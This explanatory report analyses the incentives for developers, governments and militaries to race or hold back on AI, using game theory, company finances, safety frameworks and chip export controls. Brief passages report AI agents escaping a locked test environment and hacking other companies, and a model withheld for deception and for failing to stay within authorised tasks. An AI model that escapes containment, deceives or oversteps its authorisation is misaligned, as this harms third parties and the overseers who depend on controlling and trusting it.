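# Incentives for cooperation on AI among developers, governments and militaries

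## What does cooperation on AI mean, and why might actors who would gain from it fail to cooperate?

A handful of companies build the most capable general-purpose AI models, and governments and armed forces rely on such models more each year. All of them would suffer if a powerful system escaped control, so all of them could gain from limits on the most dangerous work. But each also stands to lose if it accepts limits that a rival ignores. Researchers study when self-interest leads these actors to race and when it leads them to hold back. Actors race when they advance AI capabilities as fast as possible, whatever the state of safety work, and hold back when they develop AI more slowly or more carefully than they could.

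In July 2026, Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* that people who build AI in the United States increasingly agreed that a slowdown might soon be necessary, and that no company could slow down alone without falling behind. OpenAI had just disclosed that its AI agents had broken out of a locked test environment and hacked at least two other companies. More than 1,200 employees of AI companies had petitioned Washington to support an international framework for slowing development. But roughly 40% of the stock market depended on AI, and there was a fear that China would take the lead if the United States held back. Axios called the situation a classic prisoner's dilemma, which is a precise claim about what each side wants and may be wrong.

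### What counts as cooperation

Actors cooperate when each accepts a burden or a limit on the understanding that the others will do the same. They can do this and remain rivals. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, count companies as cooperating when they keep up an acceptable level of investment in safety, even if they still compete hard in research.

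Keohane's *After Hegemony* distinguishes cooperation from harmony, in which each actor's selfish policy happens to help the others reach their goals. A developer that tests its model thoroughly because customers will pay for reliability needs no agreement with anyone. Testing becomes a matter of cooperation only when the developer would prefer to skip it.

Forms of cooperation on AI differ in how much participants must give up. Sharing safety findings usually requires the least. A developer that tells its rivals how a model got out of a test environment suffers some embarrassment and perhaps reveals a little about its methods. Common testing requires more, because outsiders see the system and may find a reason to delay its release. The nuclear industry accepted something similar after the Three Mile Island accident, when it created and paid for a private body to evaluate its plants, as OpenAI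 noted in *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019). Limits on use mean giving up revenue or military advantage, as when a company declines to sell a kind of facial recognition or two states agree not to field drones that kill without human confirmation. A joint slowdown delays every participant. Joint development is the most demanding form, because rivals must pool staff, secrets and computing power. OpenAI promised a version of it in 2018, when it said it would stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that came close to human-level general AI first.

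This order is only approximate, since an army may find a ban on its best weapon harder to accept than a short pause in research. The law can also make the easier forms of cooperation harder. Felstead (2025) warns in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of American antitrust law, which forbids competitors to collude, may deter developers from joint testing and information sharing even where the benefit is clear.

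Three kinds of actor face these choices. Developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, need revenue, investors and scarce staff to keep operating. Governments can impose binding rules on developers in their own territory, but not on the other governments they compete with. Armed forces answer to governments, but they also worry about what an enemy could do with a system they had declined to build.

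### Three games

Game theory studies situations in which one actor's best choice depends on what others do. Game theorists call the actors players, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* counts firms and countries, as well as people, as players. A payoff is a number that ranks an outcome for one player. In the tables below, 4 marks the best outcome and 1 the worst. Only the order matters, so 4 is not twice as good as 2. A player's best reply is the choice that gives it the highest payoff, given what the others do. When every player's choice is a best reply to the others' choices, no player can gain by changing course alone. Such a combination of choices is called an equilibrium (or "Nash equilibrium", after the mathematician John Nash), and it can still be bad for every player.

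The prisoner's dilemma takes its name from two suspects whom the police question separately. Each gets a lighter sentence by informing on the other, whatever the other does, but both would serve less time if both kept quiet than if both informed. The table below ranks the outcomes for two AI rivals, A and B, in the same position, with A's payoff first in each cell.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B races |
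|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A does better by racing whether B holds back (4 against 3) or races (2 against 1). The same is true for B, so both race and get 2 each, though they would have got 3 each if both had held back. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of game-theory scenarios for testing AI safety, includes an AI example in which a defence minister negotiates limits on autonomous strike drones with a rival state, and would most like to press ahead while the rival keeps to the limits.

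In the assurance game, also called the stag hunt, hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, while any one of them can leave to chase a rabbit. Every hunter would rather have a share of the stag, but one who expects the others to leave does better by chasing the rabbit.

| Assurance game | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

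Here A's best reply is to do whatever B does. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both equilibria, and which one results depends on what each actor expects the other to do. For example, two AI developers might each gladly run a slow safety test before release if the other runs it too.

Chicken is the game of two drivers who speed towards each other, each hoping that the other will swerve.

| Chicken | B holds back | B races |
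|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

In a game of chicken, a collision is the worst outcome for both players, so each does best by doing the opposite of what the other does. Two governments play chicken if each threatens to put an untested AI system in charge of its missile defences unless the other backs down.

### Why it matters which game the rivals are in

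These games differ in whether it helps the players to talk or watch each other. In a prisoner's dilemma played only once, a promise to hold back does not help, because A has a reason to race even if it fully believes B. Letting B watch A move first does not help either. If A holds back, B still prefers racing (a payoff of 4 rather than 3), and A expects this, so it races. In the assurance game, letting B watch A hold back first does work, because B's best reply to restraint is restraint. In chicken, openness can make matters worse, because the player that first visibly commits to racing leaves the other better off giving way.

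Assurance, meaning good evidence that the other side will hold back, can therefore solve the assurance game. It is not enough in the prisoner's dilemma, where the payoffs themselves have to change through penalties, rewards or the prospect of dealing with each other again. Askell and colleagues note that any adjustment that solves a prisoner's dilemma would also solve an assurance game, but only some that solve an assurance game would solve a prisoner's dilemma.

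Contrary to Axios's label, *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that states are in an assurance game. It argues that once governments grasp the risks, they will prefer a world in which nobody races to one in which they race alone, because even the winner of a race may lose control of what it has built. But a government that thinks the danger is small and the prize enormous has no reason to share that preference, and one such government is enough to prevent this outcome, since its rival's best response to racing is to race. The model of two profit-seeking firms in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) allows for both views, because racing and pacing (keeping the advance of capabilities in step with safety) are both equilibria over a middle range of risk.

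Public statements do little to show whether a government is in a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game. In September 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), he added that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead. He was predicting what China would do and ranking restraint alone as the worst outcome. A player in a prisoner's dilemma would say the same, and so would a distrustful player in an assurance game. Only the first would still race if it knew for certain that its rival had stopped, and Bessent's remarks don't show whether the United States would.

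Actors may also fail to cooperate because of deadlock, in which at least one side prefers mutual defection to mutual cooperation. (Defection means breaking an agreement, or racing while others hold back.) Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, recommends that anyone who sees conflict suspect deadlock first. If a developer or a government would rather have everyone race than have everyone slow down, a better-designed agreement won't help, because there is no shared gain to secure. It might cooperate if it changed its mind about the risks.

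### Harm that falls on outsiders

The tables include only the outcomes for the players. Much of the damage from an AI accident would fall on people who neither built the system nor bought it, and economists call such harm an externality. Suppose a precaution costs a developer $10 million and removes an expected loss of $4 million to the developer and $50 million to everybody else. Society should want the developer to take it, but a developer that counts only its own money will skip it, even if it has no rivals.

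Askell and colleagues give reasons to expect this problem to be severe in AI. Some harms, such as a general loss of trust in what people read online, are too diffuse to attribute to one company, and future generations cannot sue for harms done to them. A company also cannot pay out more than it owns, so it has too little incentive to prevent the largest disasters.

Two developers might cooperate perfectly with each other and still settle on too little safety. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a disaster matters to firms only because it ends their profits, and they note that firms would find pacing easier to sustain if they also took society's losses into account. Cooperation can also harm outsiders, as when companies fix prices. Some critics of a slowdown suspect that government intervention would mainly protect the leading firms.

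### Private information

Even actors who would clearly all gain from cooperating can fail to agree on terms. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon examined the extreme case, asking why states fight when fighting destroys things that both could have kept.

Suppose two states dispute a prize worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 10. The stronger state has an 80% chance of winning, so war is worth an average of 70 to it (80 minus 10) and 10 to the weaker state (20 minus 10). Both would do better with any peaceful split that gives the stronger state more than 70 and less than 90. Fearon found essentially two reasons why rational leaders might fail to agree on such a split.

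One reason is private information. Each side knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other does not, and has a motive to mislead. Suppose the weaker state believes the odds are even. It then expects 40 from a war and will concede no more than 60, while the stronger state insists on at least 70. The stronger state cannot fix this by announcing its strength, because a bluffer would make the same announcement.

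AI developers keep much of their information private. In September 2026 OpenAI revealed that an unreleased model, more powerful than the one it had put on sale days earlier, had proved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. Until then, outsiders could only guess what the company had. Fudenberg and Koh model this situation by assuming that a firm's internal progress stays hidden for a fixed time. The longer it stays hidden, the bigger the lead the firm can build before its rival responds, and the more tempting it becomes to abandon restraint.

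### The commitment problem

Fearon's other reason, the commitment problem, applies even when neither side hides anything. A bargain fails because one side will later have both the power and a reason to break it. In the earlier example of a prize worth 100, suppose that the two states are equally strong today but that advanced AI will give one of them a four-in-five chance of winning a war next year. A war now is worth 40 to each. Next year the stronger state will accept nothing below 70, which leaves at most 30 for the other. The declining state therefore does better by fighting now, unless its rival can bind itself to terms that it will soon be strong enough to renegotiate.

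*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies both of Fearon's reasons to AI. It concludes that they, especially the commitment problem, create a significant risk of pre-emptive war as one state nears superintelligence. This conclusion is deduced from a model in which the shift in power is large and everyone can see it coming. The pressure to strike early is weaker if AI spreads quickly to all sides or its military value stays unclear.

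Two companies can sign a contract that a court will enforce, or ask for a law that binds them both, though a law in one country would leave its developers exposed to rivals abroad. States lack these remedies because, as Oye observes, no authority exists above them to guarantee that they will keep their promises.

### Whose interest?

Each table gives a player one ranking of the outcomes, but people within a company or a state can disagree. Axios reported that in September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. (Alignment means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.) Meanwhile, Alex Bores, a New York legislator, pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for compulsory outside audits. At Anthropic, the researcher Jacob Coxon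 left rather than contribute to what he saw as a reckless race. Evan Hubinger, the company's head of alignment science, agreed with him about the danger but still worked there and said he believed the company was trying its best.

The July petition shows a similar spread. According to a count reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's had signed, though many who did not sign may have agreed with the petition. States are divided too. The defence minister in the *GT-HarmBench* scenario answers to a parliament and a public that fear both falling behind and a technology nobody can control.

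Founders, investors, researchers, ministries and commanders compete to determine what theorists call an actor's interest, so that interest can change when a different group prevails, even if no rival has acted. Askell and colleagues treat companies as pure profit-seekers only as a kind of worst case, and say they do not find this picture plausible. They also warn that companies that hear themselves described this way may start to act accordingly, which would make the cooperation problem harder to solve.

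## What do AI developers want, and what levers do they hold?

Whether a developer prefers to race or hold back depends on what it wants. AI companies want revenue, a lead over their rivals, success in their stated mission, a good reputation, and as few lawsuits and new rules as possible. Most of these motives can lead a company to do either.

### Revenue and survival

Developers need enormous sums, and they have promised much of the money to suppliers in advance. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, raised about $81 billion on 19 November 2026 in the largest initial public offering on record, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Earlier that month, the company disclosed that it had committed $895.4 billion to computing and infrastructure, with $70 billion due within twelve months, according to AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue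 but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, and four such quarters would bring in $68 billion, slightly less than the payments due. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) adds an estimated $150 billion to $175 billion in computing payments not included in that total.

Anthropic's operating result is a better measure of its financial health than its $23.3 billion net loss for the quarter, which came mostly from an accounting charge. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported that the company went from an operating profit to an operating loss of $567 million, while its quarterly growth fell from about 144% to about 47%.

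OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, took in $10 billion in the third quarter and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). By the end of November, its annualised revenue had stayed near $50 billion for two months, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026), though OpenAI said it was growing rapidly.

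Fixed spending commitments make it more expensive to delay a model. Suppose a developer rents data centres for $6 billion a quarter and expects a new model to bring in $8 billion a quarter in revenue. If it could stop renting while it made the model safer, a three-month delay would cost it $2 billion in lost profit. If it had to pay the rent anyway, the same delay would cost it $8 billion. The developer could recover some of this by using the idle machines for older models or for safety research.

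Some commitments are more flexible. Your AI Reference (2026), citing a CNBC report, described a contract under which Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing until May 2029, but either company can end it on 90 days' notice. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz counted about $131 billion that Anthropic had on hand before its listing. That would cover nearly two years of payments at $70 billion a year. Anthropic could therefore survive a delay of some months, but a halt of several years would be much harder because the larger bills come later and it needs growth to pay them.

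The same need for revenue can also encourage developers to be careful, since businesses will not trust an unreliable system with their accounts. But Askell and colleagues point out that customers have too little information to judge how safe a complex AI system is, so they cannot pay extra for a safer one. Developers therefore earn much more from everyday reliability than from protection against a rare disaster.

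### The wish to be first

A company that reaches the market first can hire scarce researchers, secure hardware and win customers who will later find switching inconvenient. Askell and colleagues list these advantages but add that latecomers also have some, such as learning from the leader's research and mistakes. In their account, AI development need not have a finishing line, and companies may race indefinitely just to stay ahead. A company with a wide lead has less reason to trade safety for speed.

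Anthropic's share prospectus is evidence of this motive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from it that the core of the company's business plan is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. By his account, Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it did not achieve this. If each generation of models speeds up work on the next, a lead of a few months could grow instead of fading, which makes second place look worse.

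So far, leads have been short. When Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model because of its hacking abilities, it expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, according to *Anthropic’s Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026). A short lead is worth less, but it also leaves the leader little time for safety work.

### Mission, reputation and the law

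As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its stockholders' financial interests against those of the people it affects and against its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. That purpose can be a reason for speed as well as for care. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it. If he is right, a careful company has a reason to stay at the front, which it can do only by building powerful systems quickly, and several companies can each believe that they are the careful one.

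A developer's mission is more credible when following it costs the developer money. Anthropic, for example, lost US government business because it refused to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

Reputation also matters to customers and recruits. The website The State of AI argues that Anthropic's willingness to talk about catastrophe has served as branding and attracted Jacob Coxon, the researcher who later resigned over the race. But a company can earn such a reputation by warning about danger while it builds at full speed, so reputation gives it a reason to hold back only when outsiders can see what it does.

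Fear of liability gives developers a reason to prevent ordinary harms, but less reason to prevent disasters they could never pay for. Fear of regulation may lead a developer to take precautions against an accident that would bring strict rules, or to lobby against the rules instead.

### What developers can do

A developer can refuse to release a model it has finished. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, Reuters, 2026). The Wall Street Journal described more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, so it gave up a few weeks of sales from a new flagship while it was losing billions. Commercial self-interest may be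 enough to explain the decision, since a model that deceives its users is also a poor product. The decision therefore does not show that OpenAI would hold back a model that customers liked and only safety researchers feared.

Anthropic went further on 30 November, when Amodei announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). A pause in releases alone does not stop a company from training stronger models or using them in its own research. If self-improvement is central to the plan, a company's internal progress may matter more to rivals than the models it sells.

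Developers can also choose who gets access. According to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, Anthropic considered one model too dangerous for the public and offered it to around forty companies. An unauthorised group got access through a contractor's account on the day of the announcement. Anthropic still extended the programme in June to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including power and water companies. Selective access lets a developer give defenders a head start and gain bargaining power.

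Developers also choose what to publish. A developer that shares a safety technique makes its rivals' models safer and loses little by it, while one that shares a training method gives away part of its lead. Anthropic publishes reports on the risks of its models but removes sensitive details about how it trains them. Some of this secrecy is prudent, but it also leaves rivals unsure how far ahead the company is.

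A developer that wants limits but is afraid to accept them alone can lobby for a law that binds everyone. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) proposed compulsory outside testing for models above a threshold of compute (the computing power used to train and run them). The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and the government could block a model that failed. Anthropic had already supported laws in California, New York and Illinois that require developers to disclose their safety practices, and it promised substantial money for the new proposal. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reported that in October the company announced plans for a further policy framework on the speed of AI research.

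Lobbying can also weaken the rules. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged that a leaked draft bill from Anthropic was not clearly better than no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law.

### Who has power over developers

Staff can resign and tell the public why. Coxon said that safety work at Anthropic was sincere but hard to protect when competitors were moving. One resignation does little to slow a company, though, and leaves it with one fewer cautious employee. Like their employers, researchers face a coordination problem, because leaving together would have far more effect than leaving one at a time. Those who stay at Anthropic have some formal protection, since the company publishes a policy against retaliation towards employees who report breaches of its safety framework (Anthropic, 2026).

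Investors supply the money, but at Anthropic they have little direct control. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a trust that elects a majority of the board and is run by people with no financial stake. The founders hold 50.1% of the votes on matters put to stockholders generally. Mowshowitz adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Outside shareholders who dislike a slowdown can sell their shares or refuse to buy more.

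According to the website AI Productivity, a listing is likely to pull Anthropic towards growth, since safety research brings in no revenue. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that the company's public-benefit duty might lead some investors to value the stock less. There is little sign that the release pause frightened investors. On 4 December, four days after the announcement, the shares were about 45% above the offer price, according to the same Fortune article that covered OpenAI's revenue, but many things move a share price, and a pause of a few days is a mild test. OpenAI has less room to ignore investors while its operations lose this much money.

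Cloud and chip suppliers could stop a developer's work faster than shareholders could. SpaceX, one of Anthropic's suppliers and also its competitor in AI, can end their contract with only 90 days' notice. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* notes that Anthropic limits this danger by also buying from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others.

Most suppliers, however, earn more when developers expand. Google and the chip designer Broadcom have agreed to absorb part of lenders' losses if Anthropic or the data-centre company Fluidstack stops paying, according to the research group Epoch AI. These guarantees make borrowing cheaper and allow more of Google's and Broadcom's chips to be used. They also give both companies a reason to worry about any slowdown that would threaten Anthropic's income.

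Insurers can encourage caution by charging reckless companies more, but only for risks they are willing to cover. Anthropic warned investors that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Customers can also put pressure on developers. Anthropic warned that its dispute with the Pentagon might lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts.

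### Promises to hold back alone

Several developers have voluntarily promised to limit themselves. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the safety frameworks of twelve companies. Nine included conditions for halting a model's deployment, and eight included conditions for halting its development. OpenAI, for example, requires strong safeguards before it deploys a model with "High" capabilities, which significantly increase existing risks of severe harm. For "Critical" capabilities, which could create new kinds of severe threat, it requires safeguards even during development.

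Keeping a promise of this kind puts a developer at a disadvantage if rivals ignore it, and the largest developers' frameworks account for that problem. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and many people took it as a firm promise to pause if safety measures fell behind. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, an essay on the policy's history, the pause was only implicit, and Anthropic reserved the right from the beginning to revise its commitments if other developers did not match them. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced some numerical limits with looser thresholds. SaferAI, a group that grades developers' risk management, then lowered the company's score from 2.2 to 1.9.

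The larger change came with version 3.0 in February 2026. Anthropic had previously promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. Its current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says of the industry-wide recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if one developer paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", PC Gamer reported.

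Anthropic's policy on biological weapons recommends much more demanding measures for the industry than Anthropic commits to on its own. If a model could replace the rare experts needed to design a new weapon, Anthropic would extend its existing protections to more kinds of use. It recommends that developers make a strong case that even well-funded attackers are unlikely to get past the safeguards or steal the model. Anthropic promises to follow such recommendations only where it can be confident that other relevant developers are following them too. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* confirms that some of these recommendations were unilateral commitments in the old policy.

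In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its *Preparedness Framework* under which it may relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing the requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Google DeepMind was less specific in its *Frontier Safety Framework* of February 2025, warning that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether others in the field adopted them.

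A conditional promise makes sense in an assurance game because it keeps a careful developer from having to hold back alone. But if every developer promises to hold back only if the others do, they can all keep racing without breaking a promise. Anthropic's condition also requires it to be confident about what happens inside rival companies.

OpenAI's clause has the advantage of setting a minimum level of safety. Two companies bound by such a clause could not undercut each other, because each would have to stay safer than the other. But if a third company were careless, both could still lower their safety to just above its level.

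Developers can rewrite their own safety frameworks, which limits how much a rival should rely on them. California's SB 53 makes the frameworks somewhat more binding by requiring large developers to publish one and comply with it, but it leaves them considerable freedom over what to promise.

### Do calls for caution protect incumbents?

Critics suspect that the leading developers' warnings are good for business. A company that is ahead stays ahead if everyone slows down, and it can afford audits that would strain a start-up. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reported that critics have long accused Anthropic of "doom marketing", or advertising its products by calling them dangerous. When Amodei called for a slowdown in September, *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* (Albergotti, 2026) suggested that a ruinously expensive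 race might simply be a poor sales pitch.

The design of Anthropic's proposals partly answers the suspicion of self-interest. Compulsory testing would apply only above a threshold of compute, and the company asks regulators to spare smaller developers unnecessary burdens. Anthropic would also have to undergo the tests, and the government could block its models. The threshold protects small firms better than it protects a well-funded challenger, which would cross it just as it became a serious competitor. But a leader that slows down before its rivals do may lose its lead, so the suspicion is more plausible for a binding limit on everyone than for Anthropic's own release pause.

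The prospectus is some evidence that Anthropic is sincere about the risks of AI. The company warned investors in it of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and The State of AI observes that companies are legally liable for what they tell investors in a prospectus. But companies also list risks there to protect themselves from lawsuits, and Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had played down the danger.

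Even a self-interested company can propose a rule that makes the public safer, so it is more useful to ask which of the company's own plans the rule would stop than whether the company is self-interested. Compulsory testing could keep Anthropic's most profitable model off the market, whereas the leaked bill would have removed some of the constraints on the company by overriding state laws.

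## What do governments want, and what levers do they hold?

A developer can propose compulsory testing, but only a government can make it binding on that developer's competitors. Governments, however, have their own aims: security against attack, economic growth, domestic control, standing abroad and independence from other states. A government may favour a limit on AI for one of these reasons and resist it for another.

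### What each government wants

The US government's stated aim is to stay ahead in AI. Its 2025 AI Action Plan has "Winning the Race" in its title and, as *Against racing to AGI* notes, calls it "imperative that the United States and its allies win this race". President Trump told reporters in September 2026 that "whoever wins with AI wins", according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Joe Biden's officials held much the same view in private. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) reproduces a passage in which journalists who attended their briefings recalled that the officials weighed every move by whether it would keep China from getting there first. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that American developers needed their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using, according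 to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

In 2017, China announced a plan to become the world's "primary AI innovation centre" by 2030. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) reports that Beijing now also wants to set the rules for how people use AI. For growth, the government relies on its "AI Plus" initiative, which promotes AI in manufacturing, research, schools and hospitals. It also monitors the domestic industry, and by early 2026 the internet regulator had recorded more than 1,177 generative AI services, according to Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute. China's chip policy reflects a fear of dependence. When the United States began to allow sales of a powerful Nvidia chip, Beijing limited imports to protect Chinese chipmakers, as Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes.

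The European Union has few leading developers but a large and rich market. Its AI Act of 2024 requires AI systems sold there to be safe and to respect fundamental rights. The EU also worries about relying on foreign suppliers. In February 2025, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen announced a plan to raise €200 billion for AI investment, including very large European data centres.

Other states build no leading models but supply something the builders need. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC makes most of those chips. South Korean companies supply much of the memory, Gulf states offer energy and capital, and Malaysia hosts data centres. An AI catastrophe would also harm these middle powers, but they have no frontier projects of their own that they could slow to prevent one. Their immediate interest is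 to keep selling to both sides and to secure access to the best models. A middle power that withholds its product for safety loses the sale but shares the benefit with every other country.

### Are the United States and China in one race?

American policy assumes that the United States and China are competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. As Graylin describes the reasoning in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, the first country to build AGI gains a permanent advantage, so the United States should go as fast as it can while denying China chips. Graylin accepts that the competition is real but doubts key parts of this account.

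Much of China's official AI policy is about spreading the technology through the economy. At Davos, the Chinese academic Gong Ke pointed out that the "AI Plus" document never mentions AGI. He thought the government put more weight on adoption, not that it had missed AGI's importance, according to Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China’s “AI+” Policy*. Brookings reports that Chinese developers compete on efficiency, wide use and physical products such as robots and self-driving cars, while four American technology companies announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) contrasts China's long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence. According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, talk of a race with China helps American companies justify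 policies that favour them.

The opposing case rests on what Chinese planners and executives say about the longer term. Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* argues that Beijing is combining AGI with adoption and has no need to choose between them. It quotes Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, who called artificial superintelligence the ultimate goal. Wu speaks for a company, so his ambition is weak evidence of state policy. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* reports that some Chinese researchers expect general intelligence to come from machines that learn by acting in the physical world. If they are right, part of the robotics work that looks like adoption is also research towards AGI.

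China's intentions are hard to infer from its spending, because American export controls limit the chips its companies can buy. A country that wanted to race but lacked chips would also focus on efficiency. Beijing's limits on imported chips are better evidence, since it chose them itself. A government that expected AGI within two years, and thought the first to reach it would win everything, would buy every chip it could get. China's decision to protect its chipmakers suggests it expects a long contest in which self-sufficiency matters more than speed.

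Chinese models are nevertheless close behind. Most of the leading ones are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. According to Brookings, one of these, DeepSeek's V3.2, nearly matched OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 on complex reasoning, probably with far less compute. Rong (2026) noted in the Chinese press article *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* that DeepSeek's newer V4-Pro, also free to download, ranked among the world's ten best models by October 2026. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that American chip controls had helped keep Anthropic and OpenAI ahead, but that Chinese companies were finding ways to narrow the gap and wanted to build their own versions of Anthropic's Mythos. American developers also have stronger models they have not released, so the full gap is probably larger.

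Even if China is only slightly behind the United States, it might not take the lead if American developers paused. American developers have accused Chinese companies of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. A company that depended on distillation would slow down when the leaders did, but it might catch up if it had its own methods. Brookings thinks distillation only partly explains Chinese companies' progress, because they have published real innovations.

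*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) concludes that China does not yet appear set on racing to superintelligence, and warns that the United States could provoke it into doing so. The evidence is stronger for China's current position than for any lasting preference. China is following closely and keeping its options open. Its preference matters for choosing between the games described earlier. If Beijing would accept limits at the frontier, an American government that races because it assumes otherwise gives up an outcome both would prefer. But if the United States holds back and Beijing would not accept limits, the United States may lose its lead, and that risk weighs more with officials who already distrust China.

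### What governments can withhold

Governments influence foreign rivals mostly by refusing them something. The speeds in the table are rough estimates.

| Lever | What the holder withholds | From whom | How fast it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| US chip controls | Advanced AI chips and rented time on them | Chinese companies | At once for rented computing, months for new data centres |
| Controls on chipmaking equipment | Machines for making advanced chips | Chinese chip factories | Years |
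| Chinese mineral controls | Rare earths and other minerals | Foreign manufacturers | Weeks or months, as stocks run out |
| Chinese AI technology controls (draft) | Ownership and local copies of unpublished technology | Foreign buyers and partners | At once for new deals |
| EU market access | Permission to sell in the EU | Developers from any country | Months, because regulators must investigate |
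| Public purchasing | Government contracts | Companies that want the work | When a contract ends or comes up for renewal |

**Chips.** Until January 2026 the US Commerce Department presumed it would refuse any licence to sell China advanced AI chips. It then agreed to judge applications case by case for chips up to roughly the level of Nvidia's H200, under conditions set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). An exporter must certify that American customers will face no delay, have an independent American laboratory test the chips, and show that the buyer will prevent unauthorised users from reaching them remotely. Total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half the number delivered to American customers, so the limit stops rising when American buyers move on to newer chips.

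Chinese companies got round the controls by renting chips in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) clarified in May that exporters need a licence to supply any company headquartered in China, wherever it operates, but a company that rents chips never takes delivery of them. In November the bureau therefore required overseas data centres that serve companies from China, Russia and some other countries to identify their users. It also added licensing requirements for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). US authorities were investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, on suspicion of diverting Nvidia chips to China. American agents had inspected its sites with Singapore's police, so enforcement abroad depends on help from middle powers.

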